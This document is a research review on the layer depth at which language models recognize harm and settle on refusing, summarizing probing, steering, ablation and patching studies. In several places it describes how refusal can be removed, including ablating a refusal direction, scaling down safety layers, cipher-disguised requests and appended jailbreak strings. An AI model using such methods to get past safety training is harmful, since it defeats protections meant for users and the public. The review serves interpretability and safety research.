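# At what depth language models decide to refuse, and whether that depth holds across model sizes, architectures and training

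## What it means for a model to decide at a layer, and how researchers measure it

A large language model is a program that predicts which text comes next after a given text. Developers train the chat versions of these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and researchers call this behavior refusal. The model processes a request in a few dozen successive steps, called layers, before it produces the first word of its reply. Researchers have tried to find the layer at which a model detects that a request is harmful and the layer at which the refusal becomes fixed.

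"Decide" is shorthand, since a layer performs a fixed calculation and doesn't choose anything. Two researchers who both say that a model decides at layer 14 may have measured different things. One may have found that a simple classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones at that layer, while the other may have found that changing the model's internal state above that layer no longer affects the reply.

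### Layers, the residual stream and the chat template

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then modifies these vectors. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers.

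A layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part (MLP) works on one token at a time. For the token at position $i$, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

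Both parts add to the running vector $x$, which researchers call the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 writes therefore stays available to layer 25, unless a layer in between cancels it. This makes it hard to tell at which layer a model decides, because information can sit in the stream for many layers before a later layer uses it, and may never be used.

Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often divide the layer number by the total to get a relative depth. Layer 14 is at 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but at 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Counting conventions also differ. The GPT-2 post numbers layers from zero, while Arditi and colleagues number them from one and take the vector at the start of a layer. A one-layer gap between two papers (about 3% of a 32-layer model) may therefore reflect only a difference in convention.

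Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call the markers after the request "post-instruction tokens". In Llama-3.1, these tokens close the user's turn and open a header containing the word "assistant" (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025, *Any-Depth Alignment*).

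Much of the refusal seems to form on the post-instruction tokens, the template markers that follow the request and add nothing to it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent harm and refusal as two distinct things, and their blog post of the same name ties the two to different tokens. The internal states at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the template group by whether the model goes on to refuse. At that later token, a harmful request that the model accepts therefore groups with the harmless ones. When the team left out the post-instruction tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell significantly.

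Specifying a depth therefore requires both a layer and a token position. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) takes most of its measurements at the boundary token between the template and the reply, and finds that the states there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models tested. States at the request's tokens vary along far more dimensions. A classifier that easily detects harm at those tokens could miss it at the boundary token in the same layer.

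### Depth in the text is a different quantity

Much of the safety literature uses "deep" and "shallow" to refer to token positions in the reply rather than layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow when it changes the model's predictions mainly over the first few words of the reply. Part of their evidence comes from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a benchmark, but to 16.4% when the experimenters made its reply begin with "I cannot". Zhang and colleagues define "generation depth" as the number of tokens the assistant has written so far. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) also describe alignment as shallow in this sense.

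A refusal's position in the reply does not determine which layer it comes from, because a model runs through all its layers for every token it writes. A refusal confined to the first three words could still originate at layer 5 or at layer 30. Reblitz-Richardson uses "shallow" in yet another sense, for a behavior that a small edit to the model can remove.

In models that write out their reasoning before they reply, the outcome may change between tokens as well as between layers. Reblitz-Richardson altered the reasoning text of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and caused it to refuse all seven benign requests tested and comply with six of ten requests it had refused. The samples are small, but they suggest that describing where such a model decides may require specifying the token as well as the layer.

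### Recognition, commitment and expression

It helps to split "deciding to refuse" into events that an experiment can date.

Recognition depth is the earliest layer at which harmfulness can be read from the residual stream better than from the words of the prompt alone. The comparison is needed because harmful requests tend to contain telltale words, which a classifier can pick up at layer 1, before the model has worked anything out. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison, although it studies refusals of questions about events after the models' training data ends, not refusals of harmful requests. A classifier reading the internal states of Gemma 2 2B predicted refusals 16.3 percentage points better than the best baseline that used only the prompt. The margin was 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, so most of what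 the Llama classifier appears to learn from the model's internal states could be predicted from the prompt. The study also reports the layer at which each classifier scores highest, which is different from the first layer at which it beats the baseline and may be much later.

Commitment depth is the layer after which changing the model's information about harm no longer changes whether it refuses. To find it, researchers take a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one, swap the harm information between them at each layer in turn, and look for the last layer where the swap still changes whether the model refuses.

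Expression depth is the earliest layer at which a refusal word, such as "Sorry", is the model's leading next-word prediction. Researchers measure it by converting the state at every layer into a next-word prediction. The result depends on the word and the threshold they choose. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tracked the opening token of a refusal, for example "I", through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge, and found that its probability rose gradually from around layer 11. With such a gradual rise, a token's probability can start increasing many layers before the token becomes the leading prediction. The token "I" also opens many replies that are not refusals.

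The token that ranks first at an early layer also often changes by the last one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions came from the ten most frequent tokens in the language, and nearly 80% of those predictions had changed by the last layer. A refusal word that ranks first at layer 2 but not at layer 3 should therefore probably not count as a decision to refuse.

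If a model refuses because a request is harmful, it must recognize the harm before it commits to refusing or expresses the refusal. Commitment and expression can come in either order. For example, a refusal word might be the top prediction at layer 20 while new information about harm at layer 22 could still change that prediction. The model would then express a refusal before committing to one.

Two recent studies suggest that the split is more than a matter of definition. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests separate best at layer 9, but the change in the stream that accompanies refusal keeps growing up to the output, from a magnitude of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) worked with models that skip some layers to save computation. In some cases, harmful intent was detectable at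 an earlier layer, yet running or skipping a single later layer still changed whether the reply was safe.

### Instruments that read the stream

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the states of one layer. It learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ from labeled prompts, and outputs

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot x^{(l)} + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and that curve (with the baseline) is how one dates recognition. A probe shows that information is present. It cannot show that the model uses it, and Zhang and colleagues have a good example of the gap: their probe flagged nearly all harmful text in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse the same material.

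The difference in means is cruder and needs no training. The experimenter averages the states over a set of harmful prompts, averages them over a set of harmless ones, and subtracts:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. Two harmful prompts sit at $(7, 1)$ and $(3, 9)$, with mean $(5, 5)$, and two harmless ones sit at $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$, with mean $(2, 1)$. The difference between the means is $r = (5,5) - (2,1) = (3, 4)$. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Along $\hat{r}$, the harmful prompts score 5 and 9 and the harmless ones score 2.2 and 1.8, so this direction separates the two groups.

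By itself, $r$ shows that the two groups differ at that layer but not what they differ in, because the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson extracted harm and refusal directions from GPT-OSS-20B at the tokens of the request and found them almost parallel (cosine 0.977, where 1 means identical), but discounts the number because the sets of prompts used for the two directions overlapped. To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues take the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request, where the model's states group by harm.

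The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own output step to a middle state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_l]\, W_U,$$

with $h_l$ for the state, LayerNorm for a rescaling step and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. It is the most direct way to look for expression. It also assumes that middle layers encode predictions in the same format as the last layer, and for some models they don't. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top guess was often just the input token again, in more than half of the layers.

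Their tuned lens inserts a trained correction for each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible, which makes them much more accurate and less biased. But it can also make the lens show a refusal before the model has decided to refuse. If harm is readable at layer 5 and the model usually refuses harmful requests, training to match the final output pushes the correction to translate "harmful" into "Sorry" at layer 5, whether or not the model has begun to do so. The risk is probably largest when the training prompts are mostly requests of the kind under study.

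Both lenses show that information is present at a layer, not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that matter most to the tuned lens also matter to the model's output, and found that they tended to. This makes the tuned lens more trustworthy in general, but it does not verify any particular reading of a refusal word.

### Instruments that change the stream

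To learn whether the model uses a piece of information, one has to alter it and watch the output. Steering adds a direction to the stream, at a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

In the two-dimensional case, adding $r$ at full strength moves the harmless prompt at $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 6)$, which scores 7.2 along $\hat{r}$, among the harmful prompts. When Arditi and colleagues did the equivalent in real chat models, the models refused harmless requests. Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction when researchers add it, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary operation.

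Finding out what the direction represents takes a further test. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though either direction can make the model refuse when the question is absent.

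Steering experiments also need to control for the strength of the push, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction flipped 23% of its judgments. In a rerun that matched the size of the push and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none.

Ablation is the reverse operation. It removes from $x$ its component along the direction:

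$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x).$$

The harmful prompt at $(7, 1)$ scores 5 along $\hat{r}$, so ablation subtracts $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ and leaves $(4, -3)$. Both groups now have the same mean, $(0.8, -0.6)$. If refusals disappear after ablation, the model was using something along that direction, and Arditi and colleagues found this in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. But they erased the direction at all layers at once, so their result doesn't show which layers use it. Finding the depth requires ablating the direction at only some layers.

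Activation patching replaces a state in one run of the model with the state from another run, at the same layer:

$$x^{(l)}_{\text{target}} \leftarrow x^{(l)}_{\text{source}}.$$

Gupta and colleagues give an unusually clear example from outside refusal. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with options A to D and, at one layer, replaced its state with the state from a task where the answer is "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so at a late one. The layer where the answers switch marks the point by which the state contains the kind of answer to give.

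For commitment, a whole-state patch is too blunt. A late state contains the outcome along with everything else, so moving it across moves the outcome too, however long ago the model settled it. The experimenter has to exchange the harm component alone:

$$x' = x + \hat{r}\,\big(\hat{r} \cdot (x_{\text{source}} - x)\big).$$

Reblitz-Richardson swapped harm-related content between matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing harmful content lowered the refusal measure by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14. At layer 16 the change was 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits to a decision before layer 16, which is halfway through the model.

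That reading seems fair, with two reservations. First, the 95% interval at layer 16 runs from −0.084 to +0.052, which does not rule out a modest effect. Second, inserting harmful content at layer 16 still raised the measure by 0.142. Information about harm could therefore still help cause a refusal at that layer, though it could no longer undo one, so on a strict definition the model had committed in only one direction.

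Patching only one token can also produce a null result before the model has decided, because later attention layers can still get the original harm information from the other tokens. Researchers need to rule this out before they take a null result as evidence that the model has already decided.

### An invented ten-layer model

The table describes a hypothetical model, with numbers chosen to separate the three events. A baseline that uses only the words of the prompt classifies 72% of requests correctly.

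| Layer | Probe accuracy | Replies that change when harm information is swapped | Leading next word after a harmful request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | the |
| 2 | 72% | 1% | the |
| 3 | 85% | 40% | The |
| 4 | 91% | 70% | Here |
| 5 | 94% | 72% | Here |
| 6 | 95% | 55% | Sure |
| 7 | 95% | 2% | Sure |
| 8 | 95% | 1% | Sure |
| 9 | 95% | 0% | Sorry |
| 10 | 94% | 0% | Sorry |

The probe first outperforms the words alone at layer 3, so recognition depth is 3, or 0.3 in relative terms. Swapping the harm information stops having an effect after layer 6, which puts commitment at 0.6. "Sorry" becomes the top prediction at layer 9, which puts expression at 0.9. A researcher with only a probe would report that the model decides at layer 3, and one with only a lens would report layer 9, though both would have measured correctly.

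The swap has no effect at layers 1 and 2 either, because those layers do not yet contain information about the request's harmfulness. Later layers compute that information from the original words. An experimenter who tested only layer 2 might wrongly conclude that the model had already decided, so a sweep has to include the layers in between.

Probe accuracy stays at about 95% from layer 6 to the top, including four layers where the harm information no longer affects the reply. At layers 7 and 8, the refusal is already fixed, but the lens still shows "Sure". Results from real models are seldom this clear, and different methods can give different depths even for the same event.

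## The view that refusal is settled in the middle layers

Several research groups place the decision to refuse near the middle of the model's layers, most often between a fifth and two thirds of the way up. In their account, the lower layers process the meaning of the request, the middle layers detect that it is harmful and start the refusal, and the upper layers generate the wording.

Even without measurements, it is plausible that refusal is settled in the middle layers. A model's reply begins at the last template token, which is identical for every request, so the vector entering layer 1 at that token has no information about whether the request is harmful. Attention has to bring that information over from the request's tokens, which takes some layers. By the last layers, the model has to produce a first word, and picking "Sorry" over "Sure" presupposes a choice between refusing and helping.

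Showing that refusal is settled in the middle layers requires two findings. First, changing the model's state at a middle layer must change whether it refuses. Otherwise, the lower layers had already determined the outcome. Second, the same change at a higher layer must have no effect, or else the upper layers are still determining it. The literature contains many interventions that work at middle layers, but far fewer tests of whether they stop working at higher ones.

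### One direction per model, and the layer it came from

The best-known evidence is from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, the smallest with 1.8 billion parameters. The team's method for picking the layer each direction came from does not show where the model decides to refuse, though people often cite that layer as the one where it does.

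Each combination of layer and post-instruction token gave one candidate direction, the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it had 160 candidates.

To compare the candidates, the team needed a quick measure of refusal that didn't require generating whole replies. A given model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens (for Llama-3, just "I"), so they added up the probabilities of those tokens to get $P$ and took the log-odds:

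$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model is as likely as not to open with a refusal token. Each candidate then got three scores on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful instructions after ablating the candidate. The induce score is the average metric on harmless instructions after adding it. The third score is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-word predictions on harmless instructions with and without the ablation. The winner is the candidate with the lowest bypass score that passes three filters:

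$$(i^*, l^*) = \arg\min_{i,\,l}\ \text{bypass}(i,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{induce}(i,l) > 0,\quad \text{KL}(i,l) < 0.1,\quad l < 0.8L,$$

where $i$ is the token, $l$ the layer and $L$ the number of layers. The condition on the induce score drops directions that cannot cause a refusal, and the condition on KL drops those whose removal disturbs ordinary behavior. The condition on $l$ excludes the top fifth of the stack. Directions there lie close to the ones that the unembedding matrix converts into particular words, so ablating one might merely stop the model from writing "I", and the team wanted something more general than a ban on a word.

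In Llama-3-8B, the selected direction came from layer 12, at the token that closes the user's turn. Ablating it lowered the average metric on harmful instructions to −9.7, or about a 1 in 17,000 chance that the reply opens with "I". Adding it at layer 12 raised the metric on harmless instructions to 7.7, or a chance above 99.9%. In ten of the 13 models, the selected direction came from a layer between 37% and 65% of the way through the model.

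The layer that gives the best refusal direction may not be the layer where the model decides to refuse, so these numbers support the middle layers less than they seem to. Suppose a model writes a harm signal into the residual stream at layer 8 and a component at layer 20 uses it to produce the refusal. The difference in means might estimate that signal most cleanly at layer 12, after the model has processed the details of the request and before the wording of the reply adds noise. The procedure would then select layer 12, even though nothing important to the decision happens there.

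The ablation test can't distinguish these cases because it acts on all layers at once. The depth filter also rules out any result above 0.8 of the model's depth. In Qwen-72B, the selected direction came from layer 62 of 80, one below the highest layer the filter allows, and a later one might have been selected without the filter. Arditi and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" and leave open whether the directions represent refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

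The addition test is more informative about depth, because the team added the direction only at the layer it came from. The models then refused harmless requests, so the layers above could still change the outcome, whatever the layers below had computed about those requests. This means that Llama-3-8B had not irrevocably settled on helping by layer 12, but not that it decides whether to refuse at that layer or soon after.

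### A contiguous band of "safety layers"

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a region of layers rather than a direction. They conclude that a few adjacent layers in the middle of the model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

Their measurement starts with pairs of requests. For each pair, they compare the two final-position vectors $u$ and $v$ at every layer by cosine similarity,

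$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Some pairs consist of two normal requests about different things, and the others of one normal and one malicious request. Two normal requests also drift apart as the model processes them, simply because they mean different things, and the normal pairs measure that drift. Where the mixed pairs drift apart faster than the normal ones, the model is separating malicious requests from normal ones over and above the ordinary differences in meaning. In all four chat models tested, a clear gap between the two curves opened in the middle layers.

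The gap widens over several layers and has no sharp edges, so the team used a second method to find the boundaries. According to the summary in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), the team took an initial range from the similarity curves and narrowed it using over-rejection, which is the refusal of a harmless question because it contains a dangerous-looking word. An example is "How to kill the process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The team multiplied the weights in a block of layers by a factor above 1, counted how many such questions the model refused, and then extended the block one layer at a time. Adding a layer that contributes to refusal should raise the count, while adding one that doesn't should dilute the amplification. When the team used a factor below 1, the models became less safe.

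The table lists the resulting bands, as Baek gives them in a seminar presentation of the paper, next to the layer Arditi and colleagues took their direction from in the same model.

| Model | Total layers | Safety layers | Relative depth | Layer of the extracted refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 | 14 |
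| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 | 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 | not tested |

In all three models that both teams studied, the extracted direction comes from the top layer of the band or the one below it, though counting conventions could shift this by a layer. This pattern is hard to attribute to chance. It makes sense if the model builds up its representation of harm in the band, since a direction should then be easiest to extract at the band's end. The pattern is probably the best argument that "the middle" refers to something real in these models, although the term is imprecise because the band ends before the halfway point in both Llama models.

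Both methods compare harmful requests with ordinary ones, so a difference in vocabulary or style could produce the same misleading result in both. Li, Yao and colleagues partly address this by running the same comparison on the pretrained versions of the models, before any safety training. The pattern found in the chat models was missing, though vocabulary alone should have produced a gap there too. They could check only three of the four models, because Microsoft never released a pretrained Phi-3.

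*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison with normal requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and malicious ones from jailbreak attacks. The curves run together through the lower layers, separate steeply from the middle layers on, and then level off. In the same study, however, a classifier trained on the safety layers was poor at distinguishing ordinary requests from harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. If those layers already contained the outcome, refused requests should look different there from answered ones. Taken at face value, the low accuracy suggests that something after the safety layers helps produce these mistaken refusals.

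The similarity curves are evidence about recognition, one of the three events. They show where the final token's state starts to depend on whether the request is malicious, but not where that dependence stops mattering. Li, Yao and colleagues seem to interpret the band similarly. They divide the stack into three stages, which Baek lists as preliminary sentence confirmation, detection of malicious intent, and semantic analysis and understanding. The safety layers belong to the detection stage, and a good deal of processing follows them.

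The scaling experiment bears on refusal itself and is the only part of the work that gives evidence of where the layers involved in refusal end. That evidence is fairly coarse, because multiplying a layer's weights changes everything the layer does. Refusals could stop rising above layer 12 because the upper layers play no part in refusal or because amplifying them disrupts the model in other ways. Baek also points out that the study covers few models and uses a private dataset of only 721 items. Li, Yao and colleagues then froze the band during further training, which preserved much of the models' safety.

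### A gate head at layer 17 and amplifiers above it

Neither a direction nor a band of layers explains how a model gets from "this is harmful" to "refuse". Attention in each layer is split into parallel units called heads, each of which moves different information between tokens. Arditi and colleagues had found an early hint, from one small model and one string designed to defeat refusal, that a few heads matter a great deal. In that model, Qwen-1.8B, they picked out the eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction at the last token. On harmful requests, these heads draw mainly on the request. When the team appended the string, the heads drew on it instead, and the refusal direction almost disappeared from the last token's state.

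*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes refusal in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, as a sequence. A signal that the topic is sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16. A single "gate" head at layer 17 reads this signal and starts what Frank calls routing, the step that turns detection into refusal. "Amplifier" heads at layers 22 and 23 then strengthen the result.

A companion study of four models' answers to politically sensitive questions about China gives a reason to look for a separate routing step. Probes detected the sensitive topics with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy in all four models, but Qwen2.5-7B answered with propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. Since detection was similarly accurate across the models, something after detection has to account for the difference in their answers.

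Frank first ranked all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B by how much each one directly pushes the final output toward refusal words, and the gate came 292nd on the main set of 120 prompt pairs. Heads near the output dominate this ranking because they write the signal that the unembedding reads. The ranking can easily miss a head that sets off later heads, since such a head can contribute almost nothing directly. Frank therefore used a steering-type test to choose ten candidates and ran an interchange experiment on those.

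The experiment uses matched pairs, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. The model first writes a short answer to the control question. Frank then measures how unlikely the model finds that same answer after each of the two questions, as a negative log-likelihood per token, $\ell$. The answer is less likely after the sensitive question, and the difference is the gap $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$, with $s$ for the sensitive prompt and $c$ for the control. Swapping the output of one head $h$ between the two prompts gives two quantities:

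$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{G}.$$

Suppose $\ell$ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control, a gap of 2.0. If replacing one head's output on the sensitive prompt with its output on the control lowers $\ell$ from 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5%. If the reverse replacement, made on the control prompt, raises $\ell$ from 1.0 to 1.04, the head's sufficiency is 2%. Frank treats a head that has both necessity and sufficiency as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as an amplifier. To check the order of events, Frank also switched the gate off entirely and measured whether later heads pushed less toward refusal.

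| Model | Layer of the gate head | Relative depth | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 36 | 0.47 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 0.50 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

(Frank lists the depth in Phi-4-mini as 33%, which doesn't fit a model with 32 layers.)

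The percentages are small. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the gate closes about a ninetieth of the gap. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs in the data produced a joint score as high. But the ten candidates were only the heads that did best on the earlier test, so one of the heads Frank left out could be a stronger trigger.

The switch-off results support the claimed order, with exceptions. On 20 prompt pairs in Qwen3-8B, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average, and by 7.7% for the most disruptive random head. In Phi-4-mini, however, Frank's top amplifier, a head at layer 16, pushed harder toward refusal without the gate. The heads that weakened were at layers 26 to 29. If the gate feeds the amplifiers, at least one important amplifier in Phi-4-mini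 gets its input from somewhere else.

The subject matter also weakens the evidence from Qwen3-8B. Frank located the model's gate using political questions, most of which it doesn't refuse. An automated count gave 9 refusals among 120 replies, while two human raters, working independently, counted 22 and 44. The interchange score measures any shift away from the control answer, including one toward evasion or a slanted reply. So the head at layer 17 may gate how the model handles sensitive politics, with refusal as only one outcome. Whether it does the same for a request to build a weapon would need to be tested separately.

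### Removing the gate hardly changes the replies

Frank tested the effect on actual refusals in Phi-4-mini, this time with harmful requests. Human raters, blind to the model version, scored 33 replies per condition. The unmodified model refused all 33 requests, and it still refused 32 when Frank intervened on the gate head alone. Intervening on five heads at layer 13 left 30 refusals, as did intervening on seven heads at layer 16. The only large drop came from intervening on ten heads spread over several layers, which left 8 refusals.

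The samples were small enough that a moderate effect of the gate could have been missed. The 95% interval for the single head's effect runs from a drop of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. But if the gate were a switch that refusal depended on, the effect would have been clear. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on all the identified groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by an automated count.

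The gate in Phi-4-mini may be sufficient to trigger a refusal, even when it isn't necessary. When Frank disguised 120 harmful requests with a simple letter cipher, Phi-4-mini refused none of them, and the gate's influence on the internal refusal signal nearly vanished. Inserting the gate's output from the undisguised version of each request restored 58 refusals. That is a large effect for one head, although an automated rule counted the refusals and no human checked them. The same procedure restored none in Qwen3-8B, but this is weak evidence because the rule counted only nine refusals there even without the cipher.

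A likely reason refusal survives the loss of the gate is that the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) also carry the signal. In Qwen3-8B, they account for about 23% of the direct push toward refusal on the varied prompts and about 61% on single-topic prompts. Swapping the most important MLP layers also changed Frank's internal measure more than swapping the gate did. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes refusal to MLP layers and middle blocks. It compares two safety-trained models, of 28 and 32 layers, with counterparts of the same architecture that lack the safety training. The 28-layer pair gives the cleaner comparison because its safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1-7B, differs by training on about 15,000 examples of harmful queries and jailbreak prompts, while the safety-trained Llama builds on Meta's instruct version, which had already learned to refuse. If MLPs produce much of the refusal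 signal, a search limited to attention heads will find real components but miss most of the mechanism.

These results don't rule out the middle layers, because a decision can be spread across several layers without depending on any single head. Frank's better evidence for the middle layers comes from changing the whole residual stream. At the detection layer in Qwen3-8B, Frank subtracted the direction that separates sensitive prompts from control prompts, at increasing strength. Refusals on the eight questions about Tiananmen Square, the only topic the unmodified model always refused, fell from eight to none. The logit lens shows refusal words in this model only from layer 24, and then for just 7% of prompts, so the subtraction took effect well before any refusal was visible in the predicted words.

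In Reblitz-Richardson's swap experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, removing harm information stopped having a clear effect at layer 16 of 32. This supplies the other half of the argument, that intervening in later layers fails. Together with Frank's experiment, it makes a decent case that refusal is settled near the halfway point, but the two experiments used different models and different kinds of prompts. Frank also varied the strength of the push while keeping the layer fixed, so the same push might still have worked at layer 25 or 30.

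## The view that harm is recognized early and refusal is settled late

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that simple classifiers could separate malicious prompts from normal ones with more than 95% accuracy after the first few layers, even in models without safety training. They proposed that the middle layers then connect a malicious prompt with negative-sounding words, and the last layers turn those words into the opening of a refusal.

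Later work has developed this into a two-stage view, in which the lower layers recognize harm and the upper layers determine whether the recognition leads to a refusal. If this view is right, changes made well above the midpoint should still be able to turn a refusal into an answer, even though the model has already recognized the harm. The middle-layer account implies that such changes should hardly affect whether the model refuses.

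### Harmful requests that the model answers

Recognizing harm and refusing usually go together, so the best way to study them separately is to look at a model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues recorded two reference groups of internal states, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They did this at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At each position, they then checked which group was closer to the states from harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused.

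Suppose that a model wrongly refuses the question about killing a computer process. If a token's state reflects harmfulness, the question should lie near the other harmless requests. If the state reflects the outcome, it should lie near the refused ones. The mistakes lay closer to the group that matched their harmfulness at the end of the request, and to the group that matched the model's behavior at the end of the template. Jailbreak prompts, which people word so as to get around refusal, often showed the same split. Their states at the template token were mostly on the side of acceptance, while for some jailbreaks the states at the request token stayed clearly on the harmful side. (The team built a detector called Latent Guard on this.)

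This evidence is correlational. The state of the last template token has to differ between refusals and answers in the top layers, because the model computes the first word of its reply from that state. The more informative finding is that the state at the end of the request doesn't vary with whether the model refuses or answers.

### The reply-inversion test and the meaning of "No"

Zhao's team also extracted a direction from each token. In Llama 2 the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. In the test described earlier, the model is asked whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly did not.

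Zhao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using a request to make a bomb, to which the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes that answer to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushes toward "No" whether or not the request is harmful, while the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request. This is causal evidence because the team altered the model's state and saw the answer change.

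One objection to the refusal half of the test is that a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would be declining to answer it. On this reading, the test shows only that the "refusal direction" produces negative words, not that it produces refusals. Zhao and colleagues reply that the direction is named for its function, which is to make the model output words that carry the meaning of refusal, and that the context determines which words those are. They accept that this may be shallower than declining to help.

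The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the two-stage view's claim that refusal is settled late. If the refusal direction is mainly about words, finding it late in the model may show only that the wording forms late, which nobody disputes. This objection doesn't affect the claim that harm is recognized early.

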